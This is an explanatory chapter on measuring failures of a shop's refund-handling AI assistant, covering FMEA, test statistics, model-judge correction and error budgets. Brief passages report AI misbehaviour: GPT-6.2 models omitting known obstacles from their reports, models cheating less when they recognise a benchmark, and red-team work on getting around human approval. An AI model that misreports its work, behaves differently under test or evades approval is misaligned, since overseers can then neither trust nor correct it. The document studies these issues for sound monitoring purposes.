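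Researchers also classify failures in different ways. *TRACE*, an analysis of around 10,000 runs by seven models, sorts them by the ability the agent lacked, such as planning, monitoring its progress or evaluating the outcome. Vinay (2025), in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, sorts 15 modes by where they arise: in the model's reasoning, in its input, or in the surrounding system. Two of these matter to a shop and are missing from MAST: a well-formed answer that breaks a business rule, and a loss of quality after somebody switches to a cheaper model. For a shop that can change its tools and instructions but not the model, a list sorted by where failures arise is probably the most practical.

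### Microsoft's taxonomy

Microsoft's AI red team, a group that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, published a first taxonomy, *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, in April 2025. The team based it on a failure mode and effects analysis of existing agents and of ones the company expected to see. At that stage, the team relied mainly on interviews with practitioners, threat modelling (working out in advance how somebody might attack a system) and its own early experience.

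The team then spent a year attacking deployed agents and checked the list against the results. According to Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026), the tests confirmed some predictions, falsified others and revealed failure modes that nobody had anticipated. The revised list has seven new categories. One is disclosure, in which an agent reveals details of its own construction, such as the names of its tools or the rules for when a person must approve an action. In a chatbot this is mostly embarrassing, but in an agent it helps an attacker plan the next step. The failure that the red team exploited most consistently was getting around human approval.

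Most of the failures in MAST are unintended, while Microsoft's list centres on attackers. The shop needs to consider both kinds, but it can't compare their frequencies, because Microsoft's "very high frequency" refers to attempts by skilled people to cause a failure. The rate among ordinary customers could be close to zero until somebody tries to cause it.

Microsoft's analysis covers a whole class of systems. A worksheet for one deployed product, with ratings and measured rates, would be a more useful template for the shop, but a company that published one would reveal its product's weaknesses.

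### Failure mode and effects analysis

Once the shop has a catalogue of failures, it still has to decide which to work on first. The traditional method is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). The United States military published the procedure in 1949, as MIL-P-1629, to examine how the failure of each part of a system would affect a mission and the people on it. NASA used it in the Apollo programme in the 1960s, and Ford brought it into car making in the 1970s.

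The steps have changed little since. A team lists the parts of the system and what each is supposed to do, then asks how each function could fail. The answers are the failure modes. For each mode, the team records its effect, its possible causes, and any existing measures that would prevent or detect it. The team then ranks the modes, assigns someone to deal with the most important ones, and ranks them again once the changes are in place.

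The ranking method has changed more than the steps. A later military standard, MIL-STD-1629A of 1980, sorted effects into four classes of severity, from minor to catastrophic. Separately, it calculated a criticality number for each mode:

criticality = β × α × λ × t

λ is the rate at which the part fails, and α is the share of those failures that take this particular form. β is the probability that a failure of this form leads to the loss in question, and t is the operating time. The result is the expected number of such losses, provided that somebody has measured the rates.

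Designers of a new part often have no rates to use. The version of FMEA that spread through industry replaces them with ratings from 1 to 10 and multiplies the three ratings:

priority number = severity × occurrence × detection difficulty

The result lies between 1 and 1,000. A high detection rating means that the failure is hard to detect.

### A worksheet for the refund assistant

The shop's team goes through each of the assistant's tasks. The table shows four failure modes the team might list, with invented ratings.

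| Failure mode | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection difficulty | Priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented policy | Customer relies on a promise the shop won't keep | 6 | 6 | 7 | 252 |
| Wrong refund amount | Shop or customer loses money | 7 | 5 | 6 | 210 |
| Refund to the wrong customer | A stranger receives the money | 9 | 2 | 8 | 144 |
| Tool timeout | Customer has to wait or try again | 3 | 6 | 2 | 36 |

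An invented policy gets a high detection rating because a false deadline reads just like a true one. The team lists two possible causes of this mode separately. One is the forgotten page with the 60-day return period, and the other is a model that makes up a deadline without any page. Timeouts are common, but they are easy to detect because the refund tool logs every one. A refund to the wrong customer is rare and hard to notice, since the tool reports success and the person who received the money may not complain.

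Refunds to strangers are the worst loss in the table, but they rank third. Because the score is a product, a less severe failure can rank higher if it happens often enough, as promises that annoy customers do here. If the team worked only on failures scoring above 200, it would not address refunds to strangers.

Multiplying the ratings also treats them as quantities, though they only express an order. A severity of 8 is worse than a 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. Refunds to strangers have a priority number of 144, but so would a mode with ratings of 4, 6 and 6, perhaps replies in an irritating tone. Small disagreements can also change the ranking. If one team member gives refunds to strangers an occurrence rating of 3 instead of 2, the priority number rises from 144 to 216 and the mode moves into second place. For such a rare event, the team would need a lot of data to tell a 2 from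 a 3.

Car makers eventually stopped multiplying the three ratings together. In 2019 the Automotive Industry Action Group, an American trade body, and its German counterpart, the VDA, published a joint handbook that replaces the product with a table called action priority. The team looks up its three ratings in the table to find a priority of high, medium or low. Severity has the most influence on the result, followed by occurrence and then detection. With the same ratings as before, refunds to the wrong customer are high priority, the invented policy and the wrong amount are medium, and the timeout is low.

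The new table can still mislead a careless team, because it gives low priority to any failure mode with an occurrence rating of 1, however severe. The handbook reserves that rating for failures that the design makes impossible, but a team may give it to refunds sent to strangers just because it has never seen one.

The shop can justify the rating by changing the refund tool so that it pays only to the card used for the original order. The assistant may still confuse two customers, but its mistake can no longer send money to a stranger's card. This change is probably also cheaper than making the model more accurate. Severity stays at 9 because the loss would be just as bad if the safeguard failed.

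### Measuring how often a model fails

The shop has 10,000 conversations a day, so it can count failures instead of estimating how often they will happen, as the designer of a new brake must. Labelling a sample is affordable. Cemri and colleagues paid an average of $1.80 per trace, and their traces were much longer than a typical conversation about shoes. Even at that price, labelling 500 conversations would cost $900.

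The shop has to count its own failures, because rates from other systems are of little use. *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) reports the causes of failure in three agent systems. Incorrect code accounted for 48% of failures in one and 46% in another, but for none in the third, where 53% came from missing a critical trace. The samples may have been small, since the percentages are consistent with totals as low as 29, 39 and 19 failures, but a failure mode whose share varies this much is still a poor basis for a general rating.

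With measured rates, the shop can return to the military formula. Suppose that the assistant invents a policy in 2% of conversations and that a tenth of those customers act on it. Over 28 days, or 280,000 conversations, the shop would have 280,000 × 2% × 10% = 560 broken promises. If the assistant sends a refund to a stranger in one conversation in 50,000, it would make five or six such payments over the same period. The managers still have to decide whether 560 broken promises are worse than six payments to strangers, but they can now see the choice they are making, which they couldn't see by comparing 252 with 144.

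Sampling works only for frequent failures. A sample of 500 conversations would have about a 1% chance of including a refund to a stranger. To find such refunds, the shop needs a check that covers every refund, such as a program that compares the recipient with the person who placed the order. To find invented policies, the shop has to rely on people or a model judge.

### Rating detection when the detector makes mistakes

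In a factory, the detection rating might describe a gauge whose accuracy the engineers know. A model judge is harder to rate. The judge in the MAST study missed 23% of the failures that experts had marked, but that is an average over modes, and it presumably did better on obvious loops than on subtle omissions. The shop could test its own judge by planting known failures in old conversations and counting how many it finds. (Correcting an indicator for the judge's mistakes is a separate matter, and part of setting an error budget.)

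Using the same judge for both the occurrence and detection ratings can put the failures that are hardest to detect at the bottom of the worksheet. If the judge usually misses a certain mode, the shop will count few cases and give the mode a low occurrence rating. A high detection rating should make up for this, but the team will assign one only if it knows the judge is missing something. A judge also tends to report only the modes on its list, so a failure that nobody has defined may not appear at all.

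Vinay pays particular attention to failures that give no error signal. For example, when a conversation grows too long for the model to process, the software may silently drop the beginning, and the assistant continues without an instruction it received earlier. *MASIF* (2026) studies errors that did not decide a run's outcome, whether the run succeeded or failed. For the shop, one such error might be a wrong refund amount that the customer noticed and corrected before the money went out. A metric based on final outcomes would count that conversation as good, though the next customer might miss a similar mistake.

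### Obstacles left out of the report

OpenAI described a quiet failure of this kind when it released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. The models performed much like the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. But they were more likely to omit known obstacles from reports on their work, according to OpenAI's safety report on the models (the system card), as described in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the increase appeared in two tests and involved obstacles such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions.

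A reply can mislead a customer even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose the refund tool times out, and the assistant tells the customer that refunds usually arrive within five working days. That is true in general, but this refund is not on its way, and the customer will wait a week before she complains. A judge that compares only the reply with the returns policy will find nothing wrong, because the failed call appears only in the trace.

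The worksheet has a row for timeouts, with a priority number of 36, but the team rated it assuming the customer would hear about the problem. A timeout that the assistant doesn't mention needs its own row. With a severity of 5, an occurrence of 4 and a detection difficulty of 8, its priority number would be 160, higher than that of a refund to the wrong customer. MAST's closest entry, information withholding, covers what an agent fails to tell other agents, so a team working only from that list might well have missed this failure.

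Detection becomes much easier if the shop checks the tool's log as well as the reply. A short program can flag any conversation in which a refund call failed, no later call succeeded, and the assistant did not hand the customer over to a person. This needs no model judge because the program doesn't have to interpret the assistant's prose. The detection rating drops to 2, which lowers the priority number from 160 to 40.

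## Test sets: how they are built and how much they can prove

The program that flags unreported timeouts reads past conversations. Before the shop releases a new version of the assistant, it also needs a test set to check whether that version will repeat old mistakes.

### Turning failures into cases

The team starts with a random sample of traces, say 500 from last month. People read them, note what went wrong in each, and group the notes, much as experts did to produce the MAST list. Suppose they find 20 bad conversations: eight with a wrong deadline, five with a wrong amount, four with a timeout the assistant didn't mention, and three with unusual problems.

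The team then writes cases for each group. Each case must include the customer's messages and the conditions that made the mistake possible. To reproduce an unreported timeout, the test software has to make the refund tool time out. To reproduce the 60-day promise, it has to supply a 45-day-old order and both versions of the policy page, so that the assistant could use the wrong one.

Each case also needs a grader. Ordinary code can compare a refund with the correct amount, but a person or a model judge has to decide whether an explanation of the policy would mislead a customer.

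After every incident, the team adds a case for it to the test set. They should first run the case on the version of the system that failed, because a case that never fails there doesn't reproduce the problem. A single run isn't enough, because it will usually miss a mistake that appears one time in ten.

A test set built from past failures is useful for checking that old mistakes stay fixed, but its failure rate isn't a good estimate of how often customers get a wrong answer, because the team chose the cases for being difficult. Suppose the assistant fails on 10% of disputed refunds and 2% of everything else. If disputes make up half of the test set, the assistant fails on 6% of the set. If they make up a tenth of real conversations, customers see a failure rate of 2.8%. To estimate the customers' rate, the shop needs either a separate set drawn at random from real conversations or an average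 that weights each group's failure rate by its share of those conversations.

### Graders who change their minds

All this assumes that the team knows what a good answer is. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which nine experienced practitioners tried to decide this for a simple task, where a model picked out named entities, such as companies, from 100 tweets. They used a tool called EvalGen, which suggested criteria and wrote several candidate graders for each, some in code and some as instructions for a model judge. The participants marked outputs as good or bad, and the tool kept the graders that best matched their marks.

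The participants worked out their criteria while grading, though they needed criteria to grade at all. The researchers call this criteria drift. Some participants added criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and others reinterpreted existing ones. Two people first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they decided that most of the entities being proper nouns was enough. One of them also twice gave a bad mark to an output that seemed acceptable, just to be consistent with earlier marks.

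Written criteria also hid disagreements. All nine participants wanted no hashtags in the output, but one meant that the model should ignore "#Nike" altogether, while another wanted it to extract "Nike" without the symbol. Both got the same code, which only looked for the # character. The participants' ratings of how well the finished graders matched their own marks ranged from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale and averaged 3.8.

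This study was small, with sessions of about an hour, and it didn't follow the graders into live use. People's criteria might settle with more time, but Shankar and colleagues doubt it, because their participants were adapting to the outputs in front of them, and a new model or prompt produces new outputs. The annotators in the later MAST study agreed on definitions, so criteria can evidently become stable enough to be useful, though that study didn't test whether the annotators' standards kept changing.

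The shop's score could improve only because the graders have become more lenient. Suppose they first fail any reply that gives the return period as "about a month", but later accept it. If this reduces the failures in 500 conversations from 30 to 22, the failure rate drops from 6% to 4.4% without any change to the assistant. The team should date each version of its criteria, keep the old outputs and grade them again whenever the criteria change.

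### When every test must pass

Requiring every test to pass before release, as programmers often do with ordinary software, doesn't work for the refund assistant. If it has a 95% chance of passing each of 100 independent cases, its chance of passing all of them in one run is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. Even at 99% per case, the chance is only 37%.

Teams will be tempted to avoid this rule. They might rerun each failed case until it passes, but a case that fails half the time has a 97% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. They might also delete the unreliable cases, which would remove the evidence of where the assistant is weak.

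The rule still suits the parts of the system that are ordinary software. If the refund tool pays a card other than the original in even one test, it has a bug. A participant in the study by Shankar and colleagues similarly wanted to separate criteria where some failure is acceptable from criteria that "must absolutely pass".

### Release rules based on rates

The shop can limit the share of the model's answers that are wrong. Suppose the limit is 5% and the shop has 500 independent test cases. The simplest rule is to release the assistant if at most 25 cases fail. A more cautious rule allows at most 16 failures, because an assistant with a true failure rate of 5% would pass only about 3% of the time. The table shows how often assistants of different quality would pass under each rule.

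| True failure rate | Passes if at most 25 of 500 fail | Passes if at most 16 of 500 fail |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 99% | 67% |
| 4% | 89% | 22% |
| 5% | 55% | 3% |
| 6% | 20% | under 1% |

The obvious rule passes an assistant that fails 6% of cases one time in five. The cautious rule almost never passes it, but also blocks an assistant that fails 4% of cases, which is within the limit, nearly four times out of five. A larger test set reduces this conflict. With 2,000 cases, an equally cautious rule allows up to 83 failures and passes the 4% assistant about two times in three.

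The shop may want the cautious rule for wrong refund amounts and the obvious one for clumsy wording. Separate limits also stop an improvement in wording from hiding an increase in wrong amounts. The team has to choose its rules before it sees the results, and it has to count every run. Running the test set five times and reporting the best result amounts to retrying until it passes.

The team can also compare the new version with the one already in use. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends giving both versions the same questions and analysing the difference in score on each one, because questions that are hard for one version are usually hard for the other. In the paper's example, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of scores, this reduces the variance of the estimated difference by a third without adding questions.

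### How many cases a claim needs

Suppose the assistant gets through n independent cases without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. At any failure rate above the bound, a run with no failures would happen less than 5% of the time.

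To support a claim that the failure rate is below 0.1%, the shop therefore needs to run about 3,000 cases without a failure. If one case fails, the shop needs about 4,700 in total. Even an assistant with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would get through 3,000 cases without a failure only 22% of the time.

The same calculation works for repeated runs of a single case. If the assistant used to give a wrong deadline one time in ten, the team needs about 30 repeats without an error after the repair to show that the failure rate on that question is below 10%. Showing that the assistant sends a refund to a stranger in fewer than one conversation in 50,000 takes 150,000 conversations without that error, or 15 days of the shop's traffic.

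Most of the time, some cases will fail and the shop will want to estimate the rate. For results that are either right or wrong, Miller gives the standard error as √(p(1 − p)/n), and the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured rate. To estimate a rate of 5% to within one percentage point, the shop needs

1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / n) = 0.01, which gives n ≈ 1,825

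At a measured failure rate of 5%, the margin is 1.9 points with 500 cases and 4.3 with 100, so with 100 cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. The formula doesn't work when nothing fails, because it then gives a margin of zero, even for a test of only 20 cases. For those 20 cases, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 15% on the failure rate (14% if calculated exactly).

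### Related cases count for less

These numbers hold only if the cases are independent. Suppose the team reaches 1,825 cases by writing 365 questions and asking a language model to phrase each in five ways. If, for every question, the assistant gets all five versions right or all five wrong, the team has only 365 independent cases, and the margin is 2.2 points instead of one.

The questions in real test sets usually fall between full independence and complete overlap. Miller corrects for this with the clustered standard error, which adds a term for how much scores vary together within each group of related questions. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. When Miller analysed results from Anthropic models on DROP, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. Since the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, those 9,622 questions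 gave only as much precision as about 1,000 independent ones. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was just 1.10, so the team has to calculate the correction from its own results.

Asking the model each question several times reduces the uncertainty in a score that comes from variation in its answers, but not the uncertainty that comes from which questions happen to be in the set. In Miller's worked example, where the questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, asking each question twice reduces the variance by a third and asking it four times halves it. No number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds. *evalci* (2026), a software library for these calculations, warns that two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

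Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier scores. In a true-or-false test, a model that chooses the right answer 60% of the time at a temperature of 1 will always choose it at zero, while one that chooses it 40% of the time never will. Scores on individual questions become more extreme, and in one of his examples this triples the variance that repeating the questions cannot remove. The shop would also be testing an assistant that behaves differently from the one its customers use.

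*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the American standards agency NIST, distinguishes two kinds of accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the particular questions in a test, while generalized accuracy is its performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is harder to estimate because a different selection of questions would have given a different score. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the guidance, some pairs of the 22 models tested may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The shop cares about generalized accuracy because future customers won't ask exactly the questions in its test set.

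The guidance also shows how to separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The models averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging whether logical arguments were valid. On the table problems, they answered each question more consistently, but their performance varied more from question to question. A team with results like these should look for the particular questions that go wrong, while a team with results like those on the logic problems should run each question more times.

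### What testing cannot establish

Testing would take far too long to demonstrate the failure rates that aircraft require. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a system whose chance of failing in a ten-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion. A system that just met this limit would run for about ten billion hours, or 1.1 million years, on average before it failed. Testers running 10,000 copies at once could still expect to wait 114 years to see a single failure.

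Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't shorten the wait enough. In one program from an earlier experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended that trend and calculated that testers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for slow systems that testers can run much faster than in real use. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls to 1.3 years. A refund assistant resembles these systems because the shop can simulate many conversations at once. But someone has to decide whether each answer was right, and they warned that this often takes longer than producing the answer.

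Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion after also considering other evidence, such as backup components and good engineering practice. Combining several kinds of evidence supported stronger claims, but these still fell short of some real requirements, often by several orders of magnitude. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reviewed their argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and thought its basic message still held. They observed that cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so more of the doubt now concerned whether the test software and its method of recognizing right answers could be trusted. They also objected to readers who credited them with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. How much anyone can claim depends on the system, the evidence and the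 confidence required.

Their point about recognizing right answers is a particular problem for language models. If the shop simulated three million conversations and its model judge found no failures, the 3/n rule would put the failure rate below one in a million. But if the judge always overlooks a certain kind of failure, it will never find one, no matter how many conversations the shop simulates.

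Testing therefore can't give the shop confidence about very rare and serious losses. The shop can openly accept the uncertainty, decide not to use the assistant for that task, or change the design so that a model mistake can't cause the loss, as it did when it restricted refunds to the original card.

### When live conversations differ from the tests

Even for common failures, the calculations treat the test cases as a random sample of future conversations, but the shop can only sample past ones. After Christmas, disputed refunds might rise from 10% of conversations to 30%. At the failure rates used earlier, the overall rate would then rise from 2.8% to 4.4%, even though the assistant hadn't changed. Adding more test cases from November would make the estimate for November more precise but wouldn't account for this change.

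The shop has to keep sampling outputs. One participant in the study by Shankar and colleagues wanted a daily email with the graders' results on a sample of that day's outputs. The researchers add that people should also grade new outputs from live use, because their criteria will change over time.

Models may also behave differently if they recognize a test, which makes it more important to monitor them in live use. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports signs from pre-release tests that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening.

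Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they recognize a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, with or without a line describing the environment as part of a benchmark. The line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but the earlier Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. The figures come from a single artificial task in which the prompt openly mentioned the benchmark.

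*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of transcripts from Anthropic's own audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The post criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much better or worse the model behaved as a result. Without that estimate, nobody can correct a test score for the effect. Neither the experiment nor the audits show that a model would recognize an ordinary question about returning shoes as a test.

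The shop can at least avoid obvious signs of a test, such as a customer called Test User with order number 12345, by basing its cases on real conversations and replacing the personal details. It can also grade a random sample of live conversations by the same criteria as a test set with a similar mix of requests. If the assistant fails 3% of the tests and 7% of the live conversations, and both samples are large enough to rule out chance, the tests underestimate how often it fails with customers. The team can't tell from this comparison whether the assistant recognized the tests or customers asked harder questions, but it can start by reading the live failures.

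## An error budget for a customer-service assistant

Once people at the shop grade live conversations as well as test cases, they can give the refund assistant an error budget. The assistant handles 280,000 conversations in 28 days, so a 95% success objective allows 14,000 failures, or an average of 500 a day. The managers still have to agree on what counts as a failure and what to do when there are too many.

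### A budget for each behaviour

The assistant can explain the returns policy correctly and then pay the wrong amount, so the shop measures three behaviours separately. The objectives below are invented.

| Indicator | What counts as good | Conversations in 28 days | Objective | Permitted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded in policy | Everything the assistant says about returns agrees with the current policy | 280,000 | 95% | 14,000 |
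| Request fulfilled | The customer gets what she asked for and is entitled to, or reaches a person | 280,000 | 85% | 42,000 |
| Correct amount | The refund equals what the shop owes | 56,000 | 99% | 560 |

The last row covers only conversations that end in a refund, which are a fifth of the total. "Request fulfilled" has the loosest objective because a customer whose request isn't fulfilled usually knows it and can try again. Refunds to strangers are not in the table because the shop doesn't want to allow any.

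The shop has to compare answers with the policy now in force, so the judge needs its own copy of that policy. A common check is whether an answer agrees with the text the assistant was working from. The promise of 60 days would pass that check, because the assistant had read it on the old policy page.

Grafana Labs' *What if your agent's hallucinations had a budget?*, published in September 2026, describes much the same method. A judge grades each conversation for one behaviour, such as whether the answer was grounded or whether it did what the user asked. Some checks, such as whether a reply leaked a password-like key, need only simple pattern matching. If the judge gives marks from one to five, the team can count four and above as a pass. Each behaviour then has its own pass rate, and can have its own budget, because the behaviours "fail independently", meaning an agent can do well on one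 and badly on another. Grafana Labs sells the software that does this, so its account illustrates the practice but doesn't prove that budgets make agents better.

Suppose the assistant is 96% grounded and fulfils 97% of requests, but gets only 92% of refund amounts right. It would pay the wrong amount 4,480 times, eight times as often as the shop permits. Pooling all 616,000 checks would hide this failure, because the overall score would still be 96.1%.

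A pooled budget would also lead the team to fix the wrong problem first. GitLab's *Engineering Error Budgets*, a policy for the company's code-hosting service, compares a part of the site where half of 1,000 requests are slow with a part where 9,000 of 99,000 are. GitLab advises fixing the second, because it uses far more of the budget. That is good advice when every failure is a slow page, but at the shop it would put fixing frequent misstatements ahead of fixing wrong payments.

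Some published objectives for language-model services still leave out correctness. In the talk *Dashboards & Dragons*, Bloomberg engineers Griffith and Furino (2025) named the correctness of outputs as a key issue, but their worked objectives cover speed and server errors. One is to start 99.9% of replies within half a second. Todd Underwood, speaking as head of reliability at Anthropic in Google Prodcast's *The One With AI and Todd Underwood*, argued that the quality of the model's output is the only objective that reliability engineers can have for such systems. He pointed out that if a fraud detector labels every payment as fraud, the shop using it can't take any money, and the detector might as well be down.

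### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Ordinary code can check every refund amount, but the shop needs a model judge for the other two indicators because people can't read 10,000 conversations a day. Suppose the judge passes 92% of answers as grounded and fails the other 8%, well over the 5% budget. The true failure rate may be different, because the judge makes mistakes. When people at the shop tested it on answers they had already graded, it accepted 95% of good answers and rejected 80% of bad ones.

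If 960 of 1,000 answers are good, a judge with these error rates accepts 912 of the good ones and, by mistake, 8 of the 40 bad ones. It therefore reports that 92% are good when the true rate is 96%, which is within the assistant's budget. Of the 80 answers the judge rejects, 48 are good.

The general formula works backwards from the judge's pass rate:

true pass rate = (judge's pass rate − share of bad answers accepted) / (share of good answers accepted − share of bad answers accepted)

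This judge would pass 20% of answers if they were all bad and 95% if they were all good. The observed 92% is 72 points above the bottom of that 75-point range, so the estimated share of good answers is 0.72/0.75 = 96%. Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for model judges, whose raw scores can be too high or too low. The shop's judge scores a good assistant too low, but if only 60% of answers were good, it would pass 65%.

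The estimate is sensitive to the judge's error rates. If the judge accepts 97% of good answers instead of 95%, the same 92% implies a true pass rate of 0.72/0.77 = 93.5%. The assistant would then produce about 18,200 failures every 28 days, not 11,200, and would be over budget. Testing the judge on 100 good answers can't reliably distinguish the two rates, because a judge that really accepts 97% would accept 95 or fewer of them about 18% of the time.

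### What 200 human grades can buy

Lee and colleagues give a formula for the uncertainty in the corrected rate, which depends on how many conversations the judge has graded and how many human-graded answers were used to test the judge. The judge can grade every conversation, so the number of human-graded answers limits the precision. With 100 good and 100 bad answers in the test, the 95% margin around the shop's 96% is about 5.5 points either way, which is wider than the whole error budget.

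Most of the assistant's answers are good, so nearly all of that uncertainty comes from how the judge grades good answers. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend an uneven split, which for this judge means about 170 good answers and 30 bad ones. That split reduces the margin to 4.3 points.

The shop would do even better by ignoring the judge and using the 200 grades on a random sample of conversations. The table compares the options, assuming a true pass rate of 96%.

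| How the shop uses 200 human grades | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Test the judge on 100 good and 100 bad answers | ±5.5 points |
| Test the judge on 170 good and 30 bad answers | ±4.3 points |
| Grade a random sample and ignore the judge | ±2.7 points |
| Grade a random sample and combine it with the judge's grades | ±2.3 points |

The last row uses PPI++, a method that Fiedler (2026) compares with the 1978 formula in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. PPI++ starts from the human pass rate on the sample and adjusts it according to whether the judge passed a larger or smaller share of answers in the sample than in all conversations. The adjustment is smaller when the judge is less informative. Fiedler reports that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found PPI++ more efficient than the 1978 formula.

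Lee and colleagues also asked when using human grades to test a judge works better than using those grades directly. It did not work better for any of the seven judges they tried on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two replies, although stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On another benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was already good enough. Judges do worst in this comparison when nearly all answers are good, as they are at the shop, because a few good answers wrongly marked as bad can outnumber the answers that are actually bad.

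The 1978 formula remains valid when the share of good answers changes, as long as the judge's error rates on good and bad answers stay the same. The shop can therefore test the judge once and reuse the result for months, whereas a random sample describes only the period it came from.

### When the model changes

Reusing the judge's error rates after a model swap is risky, because the judge may detect one model's mistakes more reliably than another's. Fiedler measures a judge by J, the share of good answers it accepts minus the share of bad answers it accepts. A perfect judge has a J of 1, and a judge that accepts good and bad answers equally often has a J of 0. The shop's judge has a J of 0.75. J is also the denominator of the correction formula, so when it is small, small errors in the inputs become large errors in the result.

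In Fiedler's test on biology exam questions, one judge had a J of 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates could lead to a confident conclusion that the worse model was better. In simulations with a weak judge and a large difference in J between models, scores corrected this way were further from the truth than the raw scores.

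The shop could make the same mistake with a much better judge. Suppose it switches the assistant to a model with a clearer style, and the judge now accepts 97% of good answers. The raw pass rate stays at 92%. A team that still used 95% in the formula would report that the assistant was still at 96%, when it had dropped to 93.5%. Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model, with its margin of error, before trusting a shared correction. The shop would therefore need new human grades after every model swap.

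### Failures that never reach the count

No formula can make up for a judge whose findings are not used. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. The automated release check flagged no failures in 100 generated test conversations, but a person who read the same conversations confirmed 23 defects.

The judge had often detected problems. In a later set of 220 conversations, it wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, and 114 of those notes described problems with the shopping cart or with confirming an order. But it could score only whether the agent understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's tone, and personalized the service, and it filed 113 of the 114 notes under brand tone. The release check did not use these scores anyway, because its designers had connected it only to crashes, missing replies, and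 a few fixed rules.

The correction formula fails when the reported failure rate is zero. For the shop's judge, it would give a true pass rate of 0.80/0.75, or 107%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that users can't learn anything about the real rate from a check that never reports a failure. Their exact figures may not carry over to other systems, because they deliberately included many of the kinds of problem that the check missed in their test conversations.

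Human graders also miss defects. When two people independently read 80 of the coffee conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common. Seven of their eight disagreements were real defects that one of them had overlooked. The shop's corrected figure can't be more accurate than the human grades it is based on, so it makes sense to have two people read at least some of the same conversations.

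### Alerts based on burn rate

A 28-day total comes too late to stop a problem that starts today, so engineers also watch the burn rate, which is the observed failure rate divided by the rate the budget allows. At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts 28 days, and at 2 it lasts 14. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* explains that a simpler alert, which fires whenever recent failures exceed the permitted rate, can go off too often. With a 99.9% target and a ten-minute window, it could fire 144 times a day while the service still met its target.

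Google suggests paging an engineer when a service has used 2% of a 30-day budget in one hour, or 5% in six hours. If it has used 10% in three days, the monitoring system opens a ticket for the next working day. Thirty days contain 720 hours, so spending 2% of the budget in one hour is a burn rate of 0.02 × 720 = 14.4. The other two alerts correspond to burn rates of 6 and 1. (For a 28-day budget, the first figure would be 13.4.)

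These thresholds suit services that rarely fail. No service can fail more than 100% of the time, so the highest possible burn rate is 100% divided by the budget. That is 1,000 for an objective of 99.9%, but only 20 for 95% and 6.7 for 85%. The table shows the failure rate needed to set off each alert.

| Alert | Burn rate | 99.9% objective | 95% objective | 85% objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of budget in 1 hour | 14.4 | 1.44% | 72% | Cannot fire |
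| 5% of budget in 6 hours | 6 | 0.6% | 30% | 90% |
| 10% of budget in 3 days | 1 | 0.1% | 5% | 15% |

Google's chapter notes that with a target of 90%, even a total outage would not set off the hourly alert, and it advises teams to adjust the settings. A team with such a target that copies the original settings without checking could end up relying on an alert that can never go off.

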